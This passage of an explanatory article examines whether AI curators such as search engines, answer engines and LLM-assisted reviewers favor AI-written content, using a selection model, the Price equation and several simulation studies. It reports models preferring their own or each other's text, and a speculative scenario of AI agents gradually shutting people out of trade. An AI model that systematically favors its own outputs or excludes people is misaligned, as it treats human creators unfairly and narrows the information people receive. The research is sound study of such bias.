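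Counting the AI-generated videos in a new account's feed gives only their share of recommendations. To show bias, an auditor would also need to know their share of eligible uploads and have some measure of quality, such as how long viewers keep watching when a video appears in a random position.

### Rules that exclude or demote AI work

Some platforms deliberately select against AI work. The music shop Bandcamp has banned AI-generated music, The Decoder reports. Deezer plans to introduce an option before the end of 2026 that lets users remove it from their search results. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*, Deezer will also delete AI tracks that are used for streaming fraud or that nobody has played for six months. TIDAL says it will tag fully AI-generated music and pay no royalties for it, and Qobuz and Apple Music have introduced tags.

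The NeurIPS position paper track required authors to write their papers substantially themselves. It rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review and asked for evidence of the authors' own work on another 123. ICLR allows AI use in papers and reviews, but authors and reviewers must disclose it and take responsibility for the result.

Jedlička thinks accounts of cultural takeover leave out resistance, and these rules are an example of it. They could outweigh a mild machine preference for AI work, at least where detection is good. But most target work that is wholly or largely AI-made, so a song with an AI-written melody and a human singer, or a paper that a model has polished, can still get through. Apple's tags also depend on labels and distributors declaring their own AI use, and they have little reason to be honest if the tag drives listeners away.

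### Where language models select, and what outsiders can't check

Only some of these systems use language models to make choices, so even a clear advantage for AI-written content on one of the others would not confirm what the experiments with language models found. The table shows what role language models play in each system and what data an auditor would still need.

| System | Role of language models | Missing data |
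|---|---|---|
| ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML | Some reviewers and chairs use them, but people decide | What reviewers asked the models, ratings before authors replied, and most rejected papers from NeurIPS and ICML |
| Google Search | Google does not disclose the full ranking method | The eligible pages for each query and their scores |
| Google AI Overviews | A model writes the answer, but how the system picks its sources is not public | Pages the system considered but did not cite |
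| Deezer | The announcements mention "algorithmic" recommendations without saying whether language models are involved | How often the system recommended AI tracks before it excluded them |

A more direct test is possible at another conference, AAAI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that a system built on language models wrote one clearly labeled review for each of 22,977 papers submitted to the 2026 meeting. Because the same system reviewed every paper, researchers could take AI-assisted papers and papers written without AI that human reviewers had rated equally, and compare the system's assessments of them. The human ratings would provide a baseline, which audits of search and music lack, but the result would still depend on how well a detector separates the two kinds of paper.

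## How small biases in single choices could add up

Even a perfect audit of a conference or a search engine covers only one round of choices. The argument that AI curation could reshape culture also depends on small differences accumulating over many rounds. A simple model shows how this could happen.

Suppose that a fixed number of places, such as search results or playlist slots, become free in every round. To fill each place, a curator takes two random items from the previous round and passes on the one it prefers. If AI's current share is *p*, both items are AI-made with probability *p*², and the pair is mixed with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The AI item wins a mixed pair with probability *s*, the raw preference rate. AI's share in the next round is therefore

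*p*′ = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*s*

Since *p*² − *p* equals −*p*(1 − *p*), the share changes by

Δ*p* = *p*′ − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*s* − 1)

The AI share doesn't change when *s* is 0.5. It changes slowly when almost all items are of one kind, because few pairs are then mixed. The table starts with an AI share of 10% and applies the formula round by round.

| Preference rate *s* | Rounds until AI has a majority | AI share one round earlier | AI share in that round |
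|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 56 | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| 0.60 | 12 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.89 | 4 | 43.8% | 63.0% |

The number of rounds is roughly ln 9 ÷ (2*s* − 1), because AI's odds have to rise ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. This formula gives 55, 11 and 2.8 rounds, which are slightly too low because it treats the change as continuous.

A 52% preference, which a small experiment could easily miss, is thus enough to produce an AI majority in the model. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, because a round could be an hour of a news feed or several years of publishing, and real items also differ in quality, price and topic.

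### The part that is due to AI curators

Human curators have preferences too. If people choose AI items at the rate *h*, replacing them with models adds

2*p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *h*)

to the change in each round, and *s* − *h* is the excess preference. The next table uses the published rates for GPT-4's texts from Laurito's experiments and assumes that half of the current items are AI-made.

| Item | Change with human curators | Change with AI curators | Difference due to AI curators |
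|---|---|---|---|
| Products | −7.0 points | +19.5 points | 26.5 points |
| Papers | +5.5 points | +14.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Films | +4.0 points | +10.0 points | 6.0 points |

AI curators would reverse the direction of change for products but only speed it up for papers. Starting from a 10% share, AI abstracts would reach a majority after 11 rounds with human curators and after 5 with models. The human rates for papers and films are the least certain, so the true difference could be much smaller.

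### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists describe such changes with an equation named after George Price:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it for any two populations in which each member of the later one has a "parent" in the earlier one. Applied to the model, the symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *z* | An item's label: 1 if it is AI-made, 0 if it is human-made |
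| Δ*z̄* | The change in the average label, which is the change in AI's share |
| *w* | The number of places an item wins in the next round, divided by the average for all items |
| Cov(*w*, *z*) | The covariance of the two, which is positive if AI items win more places than human ones |
| Δ*z* | The difference between an item's label and its successor's, such as 1 if an AI rewrite replaces a human text |
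| E(*w* Δ*z*) | The average of these differences, with more weight for items that win more places |

The covariance measures selection, and the last term measures transmission, which is any change between an item and its copy. Gardner also writes the selection term as a slope multiplied by a variance. In the model, an AI item wins 1 + (1 − *p*)(2*s* − 1) places on average and a human item wins 1 − *p*(2*s* − 1). The slope is the difference between these averages, 2*s* − 1. The variance of a label that is 1 for a share *p* of the items is *p*(1 − *p*). Their product is the formula for Δ*p* above. The transmission term is zero because items in the model never change.

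As Gardner stresses, the Price equation is true by definition and predicts nothing by itself, so the predictions here come from the assumptions of random pairs and a fixed *s*. The equation is useful because it separates selection from other causes of the same change. It also applies outside biology. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies it to language and treats the share of one type in a population as a special case.

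In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) argues that transmission matters more in culture than in genetics because people rarely copy exactly. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner drawing on five earlier singers. In one version, selection favored elaborate songs because their singers attracted more learners, but the learners forgot some of the surprising details, so the songs became simpler.

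AI wording could spread even if curators don't favor it. Suppose that AI's share is 10%, that curators choose the AI text in 52% of its pairings with human texts, and that writers replace 2% of the surviving human texts with AI rewrites in each round. In the first round, selection adds 0.4 percentage points to AI's share and rewriting adds 1.8. The share would still rise if curators slightly preferred human text, so a rising share is weak evidence of biased curation.

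### Relaxing the assumptions

An item may have to pass several filters, such as a search engine and then an assistant, before anyone reads it. Three filters with the same preference have the same effect as three rounds with one filter, so at *s* = 0.60 AI-written items would become the majority in the fourth round instead of the twelfth.

Picking few winners can have a similar effect. A curator who finds the best of 1,024 items through a knockout of pairs runs ten rounds in one selection. If 10% of the items are AI-made, the chance that the winner is AI-made is 14% at *s* = 0.52 and 43% at *s* = 0.60. But this assumes that *s* stays the same in every round. If human work varies more in quality than AI work, the best items may be mostly human, and picking only a few winners would then favor human work. Chance also matters more when there are few places, because one kind of item can disappear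 by luck alone.

The change is faster if curators share a preference. Suppose that four models write equal amounts of text and that each also works as a curator. If every model chose any AI text over human text 80% of the time, *s* would be 0.80. If each favored only its own text at that rate and had no preference between human text and the other models' text, the average would be

0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.575

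The product choices fit the first case better, since models favored each other's descriptions almost as much as their own.

A person who makes the final choice can slow or stop the growth of AI's share. While AI items are rare, almost every opponent is human, so an AI item gets on average 2*s* places at the model's filter, and each of those becomes 2*h* places after the person's choice. With the product rates of *s* = 0.89 and *h* = 0.36, its expected number of places is 1.78 × 0.72 = 1.28, so AI's share still grows. If *s* were 0.60, the expected number would be 1.20 × 0.72 = 0.86, and AI's share would shrink. The break-even value of *s* is about 0.69. The person can have this effect only if the model leaves some human items on the shortlist.

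New material can also keep one kind of item from taking over. In the next table, new items fill a random tenth of the places in each round, and the winners of pairs fill the rest. Each value is the share of AI-written items at which the model eventually settles.

| Preference rate *s* | All new items are human-made | Half of new items are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0% | 59% |
| 0.60 | 44% | 79% |
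| 0.89 | 86% | 93% |

A steady supply of human work would therefore overcome a very weak preference for AI-made items and limit the effect of a moderate one, provided curators show that work. When half of the new items are AI-made, a 52% preference for them moves their final share only nine points from an even split.

Retraining can change *s*. In the test by Xion and Nejdl, when the retriever Contriever's first result was correct, it was AI text 26% of the time after training on human text and 62% of the time after training on AI text. If *s* rose in a straight line between these values as AI's share of the training data grew, it would pass 50% when about two thirds of the data were AI-written. Human text's share would grow below that point, and AI text's share would grow above it. Retraining could therefore entrench whichever kind of text is already common. The straight line is an assumption,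 though, and another retriever in the same test still favored human text on one collection after training on AI text. The simulated recommender loop described earlier also amplified source bias mainly when users looked at little beyond the top item.

### Simulations of search over successive rounds

In *Spiral of Silence* (2024), an early simulation of repeated search, Chen, He and colleagues took 200 questions from each of four collections and had five language models, including GPT-3.5, answer each one. They added these answers to the searchable documents, had the models answer again using search results, and repeated this for ten rounds.

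In the first round, AI text made up 81% to 86% of the top five results with the neural retriever BGE. With the word-matching method BM25, it made up 20% to 58%, and human text was still the majority in three of the four collections. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results.

The simulation could have produced that last figure even with an unbiased retriever. Each round added five AI texts per question and no human ones, so by the end each question had about 50 AI texts written specifically for it, competing for 50 places. A fair search engine might have ranked them first because they were on topic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that actual relevance could explain the retrievers' preference. In the model's terms, their supply of new items was entirely AI-made.

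Their results on accuracy are more informative. Adding the first AI texts usually helped the search engines find correct answers. But over the following rounds, the share of questions with a correct answer among the top five results fell by an average of 21.4% in one collection and 19.4% in another, while the models' own answers stayed about as accurate as before. By the tenth round, AI texts with wrong answers had pushed down the documents with correct ones, so whether the top results contained the correct answer depended almost entirely on whether the model had answered correctly.

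#### Two filters in a row

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) measured the share of AI-written pages among the top ten search results, then among the pages cited in an answer. The researchers, who work at the search company NAVER, collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions. They told GPT-5-nano to act as a search-optimization specialist and combine material from these pages into new articles. They added one article per question in each of 20 rounds. Either BM25 or GPT-5-nano ranked the pages, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer that cited some of the top ten.

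| AI share of all pages | Top ten, BM25 | Citations, BM25 | Top ten, GPT-5-nano | Citations, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 56% | 45% | 53% |
| 50% | 68% | 77% | 76% | 79% |
| 67% | 81% | 87% | 80% | 82% |

When half of the pages were AI-written, the BM25 ranking raised the odds of a page being AI-written from 1 to 2.1, and the choice of citations raised them again to 3.3. The effects of successive filters can therefore add up, as the model predicts. But the AI articles contained keywords chosen to help them rank, and they were more often factually correct (67%, compared with 52% of the original pages). The test had no human judges or human-written articles of the same kind, so it can't show how much of the increase comes from AI authorship.

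Yu and colleagues call the outcome a severe loss of diversity, but they measured AI's share of the sources, not how varied the sources were. Answer accuracy stayed between 68% and 71%.

A second set of AI pages was based on clickbait in which a model had replaced correct facts with plausible false ones. GPT-5-nano had written these pages itself but ranked almost none of them in the top ten, while BM25 gave them 14% to 24% of those places. AI authorship was therefore not enough for GPT-5-nano to rank a page highly. Inaccuracy alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since 38% of the excluded pages were still correct. GPT-5-nano may have ranked the pages low because of their clickbait style.

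#### Models that read their own answers

The strongest effect appears when a model finds articles based on its own earlier answers. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews cited for 1,019 questions, such as which Twitch streamers are currently the best. A model answered each question ten times from these pages, then expanded one of its answers into an online article, which replaced one of the pages before the next round. In a more realistic version, the new articles joined a searchable collection and competed with the original pages. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the agency that produced the earlier estimates of AI articles in Google.

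A question counts as "collapsed" when all ten answers name the same things or, for questions that don't ask for a list, when every checked pair of answers says essentially the same thing. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended this way. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and method | Kind of question | Questions | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat, one page replaced per round | Comparisons | 101 | 3% | 88% |
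| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one page replaced per round | Comparisons | 60 | 2% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one page replaced per round | Comparisons | 60 | 3% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, searchable collection | Comparisons | 742 | 7% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2, searchable collection | Advice and similar | 102 | 8% | 83% |

The most popular candidates did not always survive. In nine runs of the Twitch question, different streamers survived each time, and *Half-Life* disappeared from a list of the best video games although all ten initial answers had included it. Candidates that appeared in every initial answer still dropped out about 7% to 10% of the time. Chance decides which answer becomes the next article, and the model's reliance on that article then makes the result permanent. The answers did not collapse when the model's own articles were absent.

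Collapse is more likely in these simulations than on the real web. The simulations add no new articles by people or other models, and a real answer engine would only sometimes find an article based on its own answer to the same question. Druck and Smith say they have not shown that collapse is already happening, but they estimate that 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in January 2026 were AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. These figures are well above Graphite's earlier estimate of 18% for answer engines, perhaps partly because the new figures include pages that the detector labeled as mixed.

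#### Writers who adapt to a ranking

Writers may also learn what a model rewards. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for 20 rounds in six areas, including shopping, news and debate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query. A simple statistical model then identified the five features, such as length or number of quotations, that best distinguished the top documents, and GPT-5.4-mini rewrote some lower-ranked documents to match. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged quality separately.

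In all six areas, the features associated with a high rank became less correlated with document quality. The correlation fell by 0.018 to 0.107, with an average drop of 0.068. When GPT-5.4-mini instead rewrote documents toward randomly chosen features, the correlation fell much less in one of three areas and rose slightly in the other two, so adapting to the ranking seems to matter more than rewriting itself. However, the correlation was weak even before documents were adapted to the ranking. In shopping, for example, it fell from 0.110 to 0.063. Document quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in shopping.

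None of the four simulations includes a person who chooses among the results. They show that repeated selection can reduce variety or reward the wrong features, but they can't show whether human choices would stop either effect.

### Costs for people who compete with AI text

If AI curators favor AI text, people may have to use AI to be selected. Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to a leading language model a "gate tax". People who can't pay it lose opportunities, and those who pay it wouldn't have to if the curator were unbiased. Money may not be the only obstacle, since using these models well also takes knowledge and social connections. If part of the bias is a penalty for signs of a person's class or ethnicity, the people who face the strongest bias may also have the least access to these models.

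When everyone tailors their content to language models, the advantage disappears but the work remains. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found this for skincare brands that tailored their marketing to the models. A brand's estimated payoff fell from 0.802 to 0.007 when all brands used the same strategy, while brands that did not use it received no recommendations. Each brand therefore has a reason to join in, even though brands gain almost nothing when they all do. The Price equation leads to the same result, because selection stops once there is no variation left. Chu and Hou tested marketing strategies such as claims of clinical evidence, so their figures don't measure a preference for AI prose.

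Laurito and colleagues also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents trade on their own and only they, or the companies that own them, have access to the best models. Agents that prefer each other's communications could then gradually stop doing business with people. This outcome depends heavily on the restricted access, because an agent that judges only the prose can't tell a human seller from another agent if the human can have a good model write the offer.

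Economists have long debated whether such bias can last. Gary Becker argued that perfect competition removes the effect of biased employers over time. An employer who rejects good workers for irrelevant reasons gives less biased competitors a chance to hire them and grow. Laurito and colleagues point to later models in which bias persists because markets have frictions or people reason imperfectly. Finding a job takes time, for example, so a worker may accept a bad offer instead of waiting for an unbiased employer.

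Whether competition corrects a bias in AI curators depends largely on how much the bias harms buyers. If an assistant chooses between two descriptions of the same headphones at the same price, its preference for AI prose doesn't harm the shopper, who has no reason to switch assistants even though one seller has lost a sale. Competition should work better against a bias that leads to higher prices or worse products, provided that buyers notice and have an unbiased assistant to switch to. There might not be one if the leading models share the preference.

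Small losses can also build on each other over a person's career or a company's life. Someone who is 10% less likely than a rival to pass each of five stages, such as an interview, a loan and a grant, has 59% of the rival's chance of passing all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Laurito and colleagues call such effects cumulative disadvantage and describe how they could arise. Lost sales leave people with less capital for the next attempt. AI agents that mostly deal with each other may form networks that exclude people. People's lower success rate could then become a statistical reason to expect less of them, even for a curator that has no preference for AI prose. These predictions come from research on discrimination between groups of people, and the product, paper and film experiments did not test them.

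### AI wording and machine-made ideas

Most of the experiments try to keep the content fixed, so they can show selection for AI wording. But the argument about culture also covers which ideas, stories and beliefs spread, and these don't always come from the same source as the wording. A person can have an original idea and let a model write it up, or write by hand about a model's idea.

The Price equation shows how far selection for wording would carry ideas along with it. Suppose that curators respond only to wording, that *p* is the share of texts with AI wording, and that *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the shares of AI-worded and human-worded texts that contain a machine-made idea. The share of texts with machine-made ideas then changes by

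(2*s* − 1) × *p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

If *s* is 0.60 and half of the texts have AI wording, that share rises by 5 percentage points in one round. If machine-made ideas appear in 30% of the texts with AI wording (*m*₁) and 10% of the others (*m*₀), the share of texts with machine-made ideas rises by 1 point. If people used AI only to polish their own ideas, *m*₁ and *m*₀ could be equal. AI wording could then spread to every text without making machine-made ideas more common.

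In the ranking simulation by Gao and colleagues, a document that never reached the top had about a 29% chance of being rewritten in each round, so GPT-5.4-mini had probably rewritten nearly all such documents after 20 rounds. Yet the average similarity in meaning between documents for the same query barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.720 for shopping and from 0.626 to 0.628 for debate. This suggests that AI can rewrite most of a collection without making its content much more alike, at least when it is told to keep the factual claims, as it was here. A few unusual ideas could still be lost without much change in average similarity.

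*RAG Collapse* provides the best evidence that models may also select for content. In the first round after the model's own article joined the other pages, its citation rate was 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for other AI-generated pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. After controlling for eight quality ratings, Druck and Smith found that being the model's own article added about 26 percentage points to the citation rate, while being AI-generated added nothing.

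AI wording in general therefore explains little of the difference. However, ChatGPT had already picked the other pages as sources, and a mild preference for AI wording could have influenced that selection. The model's own article was also written in the model's style and contained the answer it was already inclined to give, and the test can't separate these two advantages. The answer seems to matter, since collapse became more likely when the search tool returned longer passages, which are more likely to contain a complete answer.

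Researchers could distinguish a model's preference for its own ideas from a preference for its own wording by preparing four articles on a question such as which film is the best of all time. Two articles would give a critic's answer and two would give the model's. For each answer, a person would write one article and the model would write the other. If the model more often cited the articles that gave its own answer, whoever wrote them, it would be selecting ideas. If it more often cited the articles it had written, whichever answer they gave, it would be selecting wording. Druck and Smith suggest a simpler version, with an added article that gives a different answer.

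The difference also matters for any attempt to limit the effect. A filter that removes AI-written pages would remove a critic's list that a model had polished but let through an article that a person wrote by hand after asking ChatGPT for the list. Druck and Smith warn that if many writers worked this way, answers could become more alike while the web still looked human-written.
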